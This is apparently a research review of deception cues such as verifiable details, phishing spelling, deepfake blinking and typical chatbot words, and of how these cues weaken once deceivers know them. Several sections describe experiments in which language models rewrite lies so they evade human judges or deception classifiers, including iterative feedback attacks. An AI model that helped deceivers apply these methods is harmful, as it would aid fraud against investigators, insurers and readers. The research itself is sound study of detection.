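Everyone in the replication received the warning, so we can't tell whether it helped. The warning also fell short of its intended effect, since only 46% of participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. Their doubt was justified, because experimenters usually can't obtain camera footage or track down witnesses. Real investigators can, but they have to do it often enough for suspects to expect it. If a habitual thief learns that the police never call his witnesses, he can name as many as he likes.

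In the replication, a simple count of all details, verifiable or not, did better than the method (d = 0.80), as it had in the original data (d = 1.56). Verschuere and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer the simpler measure unless verifiability adds something. That seems right for liars who don't know what the judge is counting. But a liar can safely add unverifiable details, so the simpler measure may lose more of its value once liars learn about it. The participants knew about verifiable details, but nobody told them that the total mattered, so these experiments can't show which sign would keep working longer.

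In two meta-analyses, truth-tellers gave more verifiable details than liars, and the average differences were similar. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found d = 0.49. With a difference of that size, if half of the statements were lies, the best cut-off would classify about 60% of statements correctly. Palena and Caso (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 people and found g = 0.42. The difference depended on whether researchers had warned the participants and whether the statement described an event.

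The first of these meta-analyses found a much larger difference when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and a smaller one when participants had an incentive to seem credible. The smaller difference is worrying because liars outside the laboratory nearly always have such an incentive. But they may also face a real investigation, which few of the experiments could imitate.

### When verifiable details are cheap to fake

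An alibi is unusually hard to invent, because the police know when and where the crime happened and the liar was there. Liars had an easier task in *The Verifiability Approach to Detect Malingering of Physical Symptoms* (Boskovic, Bogaard and colleagues, 2017). Students described a day when they had a symptom such as a headache or back pain, and some made it up.

In the first of two studies, 125 students wrote without any warning. Verifiable details made up 5% of the details in honest reports on average and 1% in false ones, a significant difference. In the second study, 105 students learned beforehand that medical professionals would judge their honesty by how many of their details were verifiable. The difference disappeared. This is how the warned groups compare with those in the alibi experiments:

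| Warned participants | Verifiable details, truth-tellers | Verifiable details, liars | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahari and colleagues, alibis | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Verschuere and colleagues, alibis | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Boskovic and colleagues, symptoms | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0.14 (not significant) |

Of the students who faked a symptom after the warning, 28% admitted giving false verifiable details and another 25% said they might have. Most of the fakers who gave verifiable details mentioned someone close to them, such as a parent or flatmate, who could confirm the story. A thief who names a friend as an alibi must persuade the friend to lie, but a student can complain to a flatmate about an imaginary headache, and the flatmate will then sincerely confirm it. If the flatmate noticed nothing, that is only weak evidence of faking, because headaches aren't visible.

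Without the warning, only 17% of all participants gave any verifiable details. An honest patient who stays in bed with a migraine may have no witness and no prescription. Both conditions can therefore fail in this setting, because some honest people can't show the sign at all, while many deceivers can show it easily. The warned and unwarned students took part in separate studies, so the warning may not be the only reason the results differed.

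*Verifiability on the run* (Boskovic, Tejada Gallardo and colleagues, 2018) also found no sign that truth-tellers gave more verifiable details than liars. Truth-tellers described the effects of intensive exercise they had done, while two other groups, one of which had been coached, invented both the exercise and the symptoms. With only 53 students across the three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

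Insurance fraud is an intermediate case. Someone who falsely claims to have lost a phone while running can describe a real run, including the people they met. Boskovic and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which 77% of truth-tellers had discussed the incident with the person they named, compared with 17% of liars. Both groups could supply a name, so an insurer would have learned more by calling the witness than from the name alone.

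A thief may also have a genuine alibi for part of the time. In *Can someone fabricate verifiable details when planning in advance?* (2015), 102 people imagined stealing money from either a café during opening hours or a closed bank. The café thief can order a coffee, pay by card and chat with the waiter, then truthfully report these details, which are easy to confirm. The bank thief has no such opportunity. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer to its question "all depends on the crime scenario".

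Time to prepare may weaken the method as well. In *Fading Lies*, by Jupe, Vrij and colleagues, 64 liars and 78 truth-tellers gave their accounts a week after the mock crime. Some received no warning, some received the usual one, and some also learned that the interviewer might ask further questions about their verifiable details. Neither warning made verifiable details better at separating liars from truth-tellers. Liars gave more details involving witnesses than truth-tellers did. Truth-tellers still gave more details only when these involved camera footage or digital records, such as phone use and card payments.

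Jupe and colleagues argue that falsifying a digital record is harder than asking a friend for help. That is plausible, but the liars in their experiment only had to mention records, not produce them, and informed liars in one of the coaching experiments did begin to mention receipts they didn't have. The result also comes from one experiment with no interviews on the day of the crime, so we can't tell whether the week's delay caused the problem.

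Investigators can respond to false witnesses by asking for evidence that a friend can't supply alone. *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (Vernham, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 82% of people said they would lie for a romantic partner and 68% for their oldest or best friend. In the paper's own experiment, 30 pairs of friends completed a task in a park together. In another 29 pairs, one friend did the task alone while the other stole £20 from an office, and both then claimed to have been in the park.

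The researchers counted a detail as proof that the friends had been together only if it involved something beyond their own word, such as another person or a camera. Truth-telling pairs gave more of these details than lying pairs. When each pair wrote a joint statement, the truth-tellers added more of them, apparently because they reminded each other, while the liars had no shared memory to draw on. In a second experiment, judging the joint statements by this method made people better at detecting the lies. The false alibi witness had been in the park and could describe it accurately, but describing the park could not show that the thief had been there too.

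## What happens when a language model rewrites the lie?

Detail is useful as a sign of honesty partly because a liar has to work to invent it and keep it consistent with the rest of the story. A language model can do that work in seconds, and the liar doesn't need to know any research to ask for it. The model helps most with written lies, such as false insurance claims, reviews and posts. A liar who later faces an interviewer still has to learn the new story.

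### Asking a model to make lies convincing

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had a language model rewrite lies and asked people to judge them, to test whether detail still separates truths from lies. They used 505 short autobiographical stories from an existing collection. For the 243 true stories, writers had recalled an event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. For the 262 invented stories, writers had read one of these summaries and imagined the rest.

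The researchers had GPT-4-turbo rewrite every invented story twice and left the true stories unchanged. For the first rewrite, they asked it to make the story seem truthful at about the same length. For the second, they explained that liars avoid details that someone could check, and told it to add only details that nobody could check. In one invented story, a couple rent a log cabin in Italy and look through some brochures. In the second rewrite, the brochures are old and faded and come from a drawer, and a lake shimmers in the moonlight.

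In Study 1, 981 people judged ten stories each. Some rated how truthful each story seemed, from 0 to 10. Others rated only its detailedness, following the "use the best" method, which had worked well on students' alibis. These are the results for the original lies and the simple rewrites:

| What people rated | Lies | Average for truths | Average for lies | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | original | 6.00 | 6.13 | −0.07 (not significant) |
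| Truthfulness | rewritten | 5.88 | 6.34 | −0.25 |
| Detailedness | original | 6.73 | 6.23 | 0.30 |
| Detailedness | rewritten | 6.86 | 6.55 | 0.21 (not significant) |

People who rated truthfulness directly could not tell the original lies from truths, and they found the rewritten lies more believable than the true stories. The paper's abstract presents the −0.07 as an effect of rewriting, but the tables list it under the original stories. Ratings of detail differed only slightly between the original lies and truths, and the difference was no longer significant after rewriting.

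The drop from 0.30 to 0.21 does not establish that rewriting weakened the sign, because with about 250 stories of each kind, it could easily be chance. The rewrites with uncheckable details don't settle the question either, because their published figures conflict. The average detail ratings (6.37 for truths and 5.99 for lies) imply a d of about 0.23, but the paper reports 0.09.

Rewriting also made shortness a much stronger sign of a lie. The true stories averaged 311 words and the original lies 275, but the simple rewrites averaged only 206. If the lengths follow bell curves, counting words alone would distinguish the true stories from the original lies with an AUC of about 0.60, and from the simple rewrites with an AUC of about 0.83. The judges saw stories of these lengths but apparently made little use of the difference. The researchers had limited the model's output to roughly the length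 of the original. A deceiver shouldn't count on judges ignoring length, but could easily ask the model for a longer story.

### Telling the model what readers look for

In Study 2, Kleinberg and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrite the same 262 lies in two ways. One set of instructions explained that human readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. The other targeted a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. This classifier counted words and short phrases, ignoring their order. These instructions listed the ten word stems that most affected its results, such as those of "ago", "year" and "recent", and gave its estimate of the chance that the story was true.

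A new group of 302 people then rated how detailed the rewritten lies and the untouched true stories were. The classifier sorted the same texts.

| Aim of the rewriting | Detail in truths | Detail in lies | d | AUC | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To fool people who look for detail | 6.87 | 6.93 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 63% |
| To fool the classifier | 7.07 | 6.53 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 51% |

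When the instructions named detail, the judges' ratings no longer separated lies from truths. When the instructions named the words the classifier relied on most, judges did about as well as with the original lies in Study 1, while the classifier fell to chance. This time the researchers compared the two kinds of rewriting directly, and their effects on the judges differed significantly (p = 0.002).

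Of the experiments on liars described so far, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a sign that judges are taught becomes a target. The same model rewrote the same lies in both conditions, and every judge followed the same rule. The main difference was whether the model's instructions mentioned the sign that the judges would use. Rewriting alone can't explain the result, because the model rewrote both sets of lies. Coaching experiments are harder to interpret because some liars misunderstand the advice, don't believe it or can't follow it.

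The comparison is imperfect because nobody in Study 2 rated the original lies, so the d of 0.30 from Study 1 is the best available estimate of where they started. Lies aimed at people scored 0.40 points higher for detail than lies aimed at the classifier, but the same true stories also scored 0.20 points lower when judged alongside the lies aimed at people. Perhaps true stories seem less detailed when the lies around them are full of detail, or perhaps the two groups of judges differed. Truths may also have kept a small advantage, since the margin of error includes a d of up to about 0.2.

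Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether rewritten lies might fool people because the model had replaced them with different, more plausible stories. They showed 244 other people the summary behind each lie and asked whether the story followed from it realistically. On a five-point scale, the original lies scored 3.89 and the two kinds of rewrite scored 3.83 and 3.85. The model had added detail without making the stories noticeably less realistic.

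Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack works only when the attacker knows how the target judges. A police force or an insurer therefore has a reason to keep its methods private. Anyone who publishes a list of warning signs loses that protection, since a deceiver can copy the list into the language model's instructions. A deceiver could also try to satisfy several audiences at once, though the experiment did not test a rewrite aimed at both people and the classifier.

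### Stronger signs and warier readers

Detail was already a weak sign of lying in these stories before the rewrite. The true events were up to six months old, the liars had started from a summary of something that really happened, and no interviewer had pressed anyone for more. Judges who rated detail reached an AUC of 0.58 on the original lies here, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 on the campus alibis. If ratings follow bell curves, true and false alibis were about 0.8 to 0.95 standard deviations apart. In Study 2, naming the sign reduced the gap by 0.40 standard deviations. The same reduction would lower the alibi AUC to between 0.61 and 0.65, still better than guessing.

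But there is no reason to treat 0.40 as the limit. The model rewrote each story only once and had to keep it to a similar length. A deceiver can ask for more detail, read the result and ask again. The theory of strategic classification suggests that a stricter cut-off stops helping once deceivers can add details without effort.

The judges also knew that some stories were invented, but learned only afterwards that a model had rewritten some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning might help. I would be surprised if a warning alone did much, because it doesn't give the judges anything better to look for. They could ignore detail, which would leave them with the direct judgements that failed even on the original lies. Or they could distrust detailed stories, and so penalise honest people who remember an event well.

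Honest people can use language models too. Kleinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite only the false stories, so their experiment compared liars who had help with truth-tellers who had none. If honest claimants also asked a model for a fuller account, the amount of detail might again distinguish them from liars, as it partly did when coaching raised the scores of both groups. But the model would be inventing details for honest claimants too, and an investigator who spotted an invented detail would have a reason to doubt a true claim.

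These stories were personal memories, but much of what people read online consists of claims about public events. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested readers on such claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They taught some of their 749 American participants about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated true claims and false ones written by GPT-4o.

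On average, the lesson did not significantly widen the gap between ratings of true and false claims (an extra 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims and almost nothing for familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so the lesson did not make people more suspicious in general. But these comparisons varied only what the readers had learned, so they don't measure how much of the gain would remain if the writer had studied the lesson too and avoided its strategies.

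### Getting lies past a classifier

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared a model's rewriting with people's, using a classifier as the target rather than human judges. They trained the classifier on most of the same collection of stories, and it correctly sorted 78% of those it had not seen.

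The attackers were people recruited online and Llama 3.3, an openly available model. Each had to reverse the classifier's verdict on a story while keeping its meaning, by making a lie look true or a truth look false. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's new verdict and confidence after each one. The analysis covered 223 people and 278 runs of the model. In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model, without mentioning deception, to paraphrase the stories once.

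| Who rewrote the story | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Model, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Model, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

The model was far better than people at making lies look true, but it could barely make truths look false. A liar usually needs only the first skill, though the second would help someone trying to discredit an honest witness.

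Feedback accounts for much of the 90.6% success rate. The model succeeded with little more than half of the lies on its first attempt. Anyone who can query a classifier repeatedly can use it to improve a lie, which is a good reason not to offer a lie detector to the public.

To make a lie look true, people tended to cut words about thinking, but they did not add more about perceptions, feelings, times and places. To make a truth look false, they added words about thinking and cut back on perceptions, feelings, times and places. The model, by contrast, made much the same changes in both directions, using longer words, more adjectives and a more positive tone. Its versions were also less concrete and mentioned fewer times and dates, so they passed as true without containing more of the details an investigator would want.

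Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model has no adequate representation of what deception looks like, perhaps because its developers trained it to be honest. A simpler possibility is that this classifier rates polished prose as more truthful, so almost any rewrite by the model would raise a story's rating. That could explain only part of the result for the lies, because asking the model to make them look true worked better than asking for a plain paraphrase.

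The percentages apply to a favourable set of cases. The researchers used only stories that the classifier had sorted correctly with at least 80% confidence, and chose Llama 3.3 because it did best of three models. They also removed the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original meaning, but removed none of the model's for that reason. The classifier was right only 51% to 59% of the time on unaltered texts from four other collections, including hotel reviews and court testimony. It had evidently learned patterns peculiar to the stories in the experiment, so its failure is better evidence about such software than about the signs that people learn. The two rewriting experiments share three researchers and one collection of stories, and no independent team has yet repeated either result with other material.

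### Losing a sign by accident

The plain paraphrases may matter more than the deliberate attacks. More than a third of the lies passed as true after the model merely reworded them. A person who invents a burglary and asks a chatbot to tidy up the claim could get past a classifier like this one without knowing it exists.

Some of that change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme on a second measurement, because the researchers picked stories with extreme scores. But they picked the true stories in the same way, and paraphrasing lowered the classifier's confidence by only about 1 percentage point for those, compared with 32 points for the lies. The model's style must therefore have pushed the classifier towards labelling stories "true".

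Deceivers can benefit from a language model's rewrite even if they have never read a list of warning signs. This is not the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because nobody here was acting on the measure.

Ordinary rewriting can add warning signs as well as remove them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. One paraphrase presented a lung disease as the explanation for what a scan showed, when the original report had presented it only as a possible explanation. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings expressed a different level of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

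When a version of Claude 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased the medical sentences, 20% of them sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Another language model compared the sentences' certainty, but it agreed with the average view of human judges better than a typical human judge did. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage also made about 30% of scientific findings sound more certain.

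A reader who treats overconfidence as a red flag may therefore suspect a careful doctor who used a model to simplify her leaflet, while a deceiver can ask the model for hedged language. Overconfident wording then separates writers who check the wording from those who don't, and a deceiver who knows the published advice has more reason to check.

Whether paraphrasing makes a text look more or less deceptive depends on the detector. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, which reduced leading detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. The F1 score combines how many fakes a detector catches with how often the articles it flags are fake. In other research, detectors wrongly flagged real news as fake after a model had paraphrased it. A model's style could therefore count against an honest publisher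 with these news detectors, whereas with Pfründer and colleagues' classifier it helped liars and didn't harm honest writers.

### Looking for the machine instead

Rewriting leaves its own traces. Pfründer and colleagues trained simple programs to tell rewritten stories from originals. The programs made almost no mistakes with the model's rewrites and were right 70% to 77% of the time with the human ones. Perhaps readers could look for signs that a machine rewrote the story instead of signs of lying.

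In an early study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions like those in dating, freelance and Airbnb profiles were written by real users or generated by GPT-2 or GPT-3. In the three main experiments, participants answered correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor immediate feedback on each answer improved their accuracy.

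The participants tended to make the same mistakes, so they weren't guessing at random. They took family stories, contractions and the word "I" as signs of a human writer. They also suspected that a model had written the texts with grammatical errors, although these were more often written by people. Three of their signs were valid, since the models produced more nonsense and repetition and fewer conversational words. A rule based only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time.

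Jakesch and colleagues then used these beliefs to deceive readers. They trained programs to predict which texts people would think a human had written, generated many profiles, and kept the fifth that scored highest. New participants judged these profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that humans had written. The programs predicted individual judgements with only about 58% accuracy, but that was enough to select profiles that seemed more human than those written by humans.

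This experiment demonstrated Goodhart's law with human readers as the measure, several years before the rewriting experiments. Unlike in those experiments, nobody had taught the readers these signs, most of the signs had never been valid, and the profiles weren't necessarily false. The experiment shows that a deceiver can exploit what an audience already believes about writing without improving the writing in any other way.

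Most readers still can't recognise machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell the work of six language models from human writing. But in *A moral Turing test*, people identified a model's moral judgements at better than chance, even after researchers had made the judgements sound more human. They again relied partly on first-person wording.

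People who often use language models can be much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired five people who often used language models for writing and editing. They read 300 articles, half of them machine-written, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. Some of the articles had been paraphrased, and others came from a model told to sound human. Four people with little such experience caught 57% of the machine-written articles in one batch, but also flagged 52% of the human ones.

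One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of those o1-pro wrote to sound human. Russell and colleagues found that this expert had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer. The other four used a wider range of signs and outvoted this expert.

The experts' skill was also hard to write down. Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' explanations into a guide and had GPT-4o use it to judge the same articles. With the guide, GPT-4o detected all of the ordinary GPT-4o articles, but only one in thirty of those o1-pro had written to sound human. The guide alone did not give GPT-4o the experts' ability, though a human reader might get more out of it.

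Recognising machine writing also does little to identify a lie when many honest writers use language models too. Suppose that 20% of messages are deceptive, and that 90% of deceivers and 60% of honest writers use a language model. A reader who always recognises machine writing should then put the chance that a machine-written message is deceptive at 27%, up from 20%. If honest writers come to use models as often as deceivers do, recognising machine writing will not help the reader detect deception at all.

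## Have published warning signs stopped working outside the laboratory?

In the rewriting experiments, researchers decided which instructions mentioned the sign, so they could attribute a change in the lies to knowledge of it. Outside the laboratory, a published sign can become rarer for two reasons. Deceivers may have read about it and started avoiding it, an example of Goodhart's law. Or, because the tools for making false messages keep improving, they may have switched to one that no longer produces the sign, as they would have done even if nobody had published it.

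Keeping a warning sign private helps only if deceivers are changing their behavior in response to it. If the sign is failing because their tools are improving, it will stop working even if it is kept private, and the publisher's main job is to withdraw it in time.

Timing offers some evidence of whether a warning sign faded because deceivers reacted to its publication or because their tools improved, but publication and the release of a better tool often happen within months of each other. Comparing published signs with similar ones that nobody has written about helps more. Only the published signs should fade if deceivers are reacting, whereas both should fade if the tools are improving. The most direct evidence would come from deceivers' own instructions, or from comparing people who use the same tool but differ in whether they have seen a published list.

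### Bad spelling in fraudulent email

In a phishing message, the sender poses as a trusted person or organisation so that the recipient will open a harmful link or hand over a password. A postcard from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2021), lists misspelling and poor grammar among the signs of phishing, along with generic greetings and links that don't match their text.

The advice has since changed. In 2025, CISA's *Recognize and Report Phishing* said that poor grammar "used to be" a common sign but that some emails now have perfect grammar because of AI. It told readers to look for other signs, such as urgent language and misspelled addresses like amazan.com. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI would make phishing messages hard to identify, according to The Guardian's *AI will make scam emails look genuine, UK cybersecurity agency warns* (2024). By early 2026,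 NCSC advice also said that bad spelling used to make scams easier to spot.

Other publishers have kept poor spelling as a warning sign. In January 2026, NI Cyber Security Centre's *Tips to help you identify the most common phishing attacks* still told staff in Northern Ireland to look out for poor spelling, grammar and punctuation. *How to spot an email scam*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, still included a question about spelling in September 2026, though it added that scammers are getting better at avoiding mistakes.

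Well-written phishing emails can be effective. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, language models looked up information about individual volunteers and wrote each of them a personal email. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same percentage as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, and it used models that are now old. In a 2023 test by IBM at a healthcare company, 11% of employees clicked on a phishing email that ChatGPT wrote in five minutes, and 14% clicked on one that IBM's own specialists wrote in about 16 hours.

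These rates don't show how much correct spelling contributed. Heiding's AI-written emails were personal as well as fluent, so the gap between 12% and 54% mostly reflects differences other than spelling. IBM compared two well-written emails. To test spelling mistakes as a warning sign, researchers would need to send people the same email with and without them.

Better technology seems a more likely explanation than fraudsters reacting to the advice. They could have run a free spell-checker at any time in the previous twenty years, and many didn't bother. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for an email in English now gets correct spelling without thinking about it. But the agencies' pages show what the agencies believe about phishing, which may differ from what fraudsters send. Researchers could settle the question by counting mistakes in archived phishing emails month by month and comparing the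 trend with that of another easily removed sign, such as generic greetings. If fraudsters had been studying the lists, both signs should have declined before chatbots arrived.

### Why a fraudster might keep an obvious sign

Some fraudsters may have had a reason to leave the warning signs in their emails. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley considered emails that offer a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment. Most people know this story as a joke, yet 51% of the scam emails in one collection he examined mentioned Nigeria, even though a scammer could easily name another country.

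Herley's explanation is that emails cost almost nothing to send but replies are expensive. Someone who answers may need weeks of correspondence before paying, and many people who answer will become suspicious and never pay. If G is the scammer's profit from a person who pays and C is the cost of the time wasted on one who doesn't, then

profit = (number who pay × G) − (number who reply but don't pay × C)

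An absurd story puts off most of the people who would have dropped out later. Suppose that G is $1,000, and that a believable email attracts 1,000 replies and an absurd one only 50:

| Email | Replies | People who would pay | Profit if C is $20 | Profit if C is $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 10 | −$9,800 | $9,010 |
| Absurd | 50 | 5 | $4,100 | $4,955 |

When wasted conversations cost $20 each, the scammer does better with the absurd email even though it loses half of the victims. The sign survives publication because the scammer wants wary readers to recognise it. Deceivers therefore don't always drop a sign they know about. As with the costly signs of honesty described earlier, whether a sign survives depends on whether the deceiver would gain by changing.

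Herley offered a model rather than an experiment, and his argument was about the far-fetched story. Others have extended it to spelling mistakes, which might be unintentional. His argument also applies only to frauds that require a lot of work after the first reply. A criminal who wants a password can collect it from a fake login page without exchanging any messages, and so has little reason to discourage anyone.

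Language models may be removing the incentive even where it existed. If a chatbot can handle the correspondence, C falls and the believable email earns more, as the last column of the table shows. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan raised this possibility in *Wired* in 2023. If they are right, obvious signs could disappear from these emails because answering people takes less work, again without any reaction to published advice.

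### Phishing training at a hospital system

Many employers teach the signs of phishing by sending employees fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who each received eight fake emails between January and October 2023.

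The hospital system randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. Two groups saw general advice, either as a page to read or as an interactive exercise. The other two saw similar lessons about the email they had clicked on. One version reproduced the email and marked its warning signs in red. Employees also received the emails in different orders, so that an easily recognized email late in the trial would not look like an effect of training.

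The table gives the percentage who clicked for five of the ten emails. Each training column is the average of the two groups that received that kind of lesson.

| Subject of the email | No training | General advice | Signs explained in the email itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.7% | 17.9% |
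| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.6% | 30.9% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Training reduced clicking by 1.7 percentage points on average, which was statistically significant but tiny compared with the differences between emails. An attacker who switched from the email about a login problem to the one about vacation policy would gain far more clicks than training could prevent. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the required annual security course.

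Explaining the signs in the actual email worked no better than general advice, but few people studied either lesson. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The trial therefore measured the effect of an employer offering a lesson about signs, rather than the effect of learning them.

People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people in the same groups who hadn't. Perhaps the lesson taught them something, or perhaps conscientious employees both finish lessons and read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because completing a lesson that was only a page to read brought no such benefit. Each additional page-based lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. But only people who keep clicking can keep completing lessons,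 so this increase may partly reflect that they were already more likely to click, even though the analysis accounted for earlier clicks.

An earlier trial at a large company gave a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, showed a training page to a random half of the employees who fell for a fake email. That half later clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study by the same team found a small benefit from training, but people who only received emails warning of consequences did just as well. If so, the benefit may come from being reminded that phishing exists rather than from learning the signs.

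We can't tell from this whether the signs lose their value once attackers know them, because the hospital used ready-made emails from a security company and nobody rewrote them to get past employees who had taken the lessons. The trial also counted only clicks on fake phishing emails, not how employees treated genuine ones, so we can't say whether they got slightly better at spotting fakes or just became more suspicious of all emails. The trial does show that a sign can fail in practice even when no deceiver adapts, because people don't spend ten seconds reading about it.

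### Blinking and hands

One of the best-known stories of deceivers reacting to a published warning sign involves a visual flaw in fake videos. In June 2018, Siwei Lyu and two colleagues at the University at Albany posted a paper on detecting such videos by their lack of blinking. The programs that made the videos learned a person's face from photographs, and people seldom publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. So the faces they produced hardly ever blinked, while a real person normally blinks every few seconds.

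Lyu told *Wired* that within weeks his team received anonymous emails with links to fake videos in which people blinked more normally. Whoever sent them had evidently noticed the research. Someone making such videos could fix the flaw by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data.

This is good evidence that somebody reacted, but only an anecdote about a few videos whose makers were showing off to a researcher. Blinking would probably have improved anyway, because many later programs copy a real actor's movements, including the blinks. Public advice was slower to change, and a few years later a guide from MIT Media Lab still suggested checking whether a person blinked enough or too much.

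Deepfake programs can also reproduce a sign of authenticity by accident, even if nobody using them knows about it. Some detection software looks for the faint changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes, on the assumption that a fabricated face has no pulse. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), Clemens Seibold and colleagues found a heartbeat in recent fake videos, carried over from the video of the real person whose movements the program had copied.

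Malformed hands seem to be a similar case. In 2022 and early 2023, image generators often drew six fingers or fused ones, because hands take many positions and are small or half hidden in most photographs. News outlets told readers to count the fingers. The fifth version of the image generator Midjourney, released in March 2023, drew hands much better. Its developers had a commercial reason to improve them, since customers who wanted portraits or advertisements also disliked six fingers. Faces, fabric and lettering also got better over the following years, as we would expect from general improvement.

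Deceivers can respond to advice about checking hands without a better generator, by making twenty images and publishing the one with normal hands, or by cropping the hands out. In a 2025 study, Negar Kamali and colleagues collected about 750,000 judgements of real and generated images, and found that human selection of the generated images affected how well people could recognise them. To tell whether deceivers are reacting to the guides or generators are improving, researchers could compare images that people circulate as real with unselected output from the same generator. If the circulated images have fewer bad hands but just as many flaws that no guide mentions, somebody has been selecting images with the guides in mind.

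The advice remains mixed. In December 2024 and May 2025, the FBI told the public to look for distorted hands or feet, though in May it also said that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. In early 2026, the NCSC listed images that feel "off", along with bad spelling, among the signs that used to give scams away. Counting fingers will still catch some careless fakes, but a correct count is no longer a reason to believe a picture.

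### Phrases that suggest a chatbot wrote the text

In March and April 2024, several research papers identified words that ChatGPT used far more often than people did, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of 1.29 million scientific papers posted online from 2018 to 2024. The words that the earlier papers had made well known began to appear less often in April 2024, but "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also tends to use, became steadily more common.

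This comes close to comparing published signs with unpublished ones, because Geng and Trotta had named "significant" and "additionally" in an April 2024 paper but few people noticed. By early 2025 that paper had 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers that publicized the notorious words. Geng and Trotta conclude that scientists kept using language models but avoided words that might give them away. They reject the main alternative explanation, the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, because the decline began too early.

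Their conclusion is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. In April 2024, OpenAI also put an updated GPT-4 Turbo into ChatGPT and said it would write more directly and less verbosely. A new model could use "delve" less and "significant" as much as before. "Significant" is such an ordinary word in science that an author who knew it was a warning sign might not bother to remove it. Authors can easily cut down on these words, though. When Geng and Trotta told a small version of GPT-4o not to use four of them, it used them less but didn't stop entirely.

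The longest public list is Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors published in August 2025 to help find undisclosed AI text. It includes inflated claims of importance, vague attributions such as "experts argue", groups of three and "not just X, but Y". The editors also list typical words by period. They give about twenty for GPT-4, in 2023 and early 2024. For GPT-5, from mid-2025, they give only four, plus phrases that stress how much media coverage a subject has received. This suggests that changes in the models explain much of the decline, although developers may have made some of those changes because users complained about the well-known phrases.

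The signs have not disappeared from the web as a whole. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center. The first three columns below show uses per 10,000 words on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The last shows the share of all .com pages, old and new, that a detection program classified as written or substantially edited by AI.

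| Period | Em dashes | Typical AI words | "Not just X, it's Y" | .com pages classified as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| Early 2024 | 5.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 | 3.8% |
| Early 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 | 5.5% |
| Early 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 9.4% |

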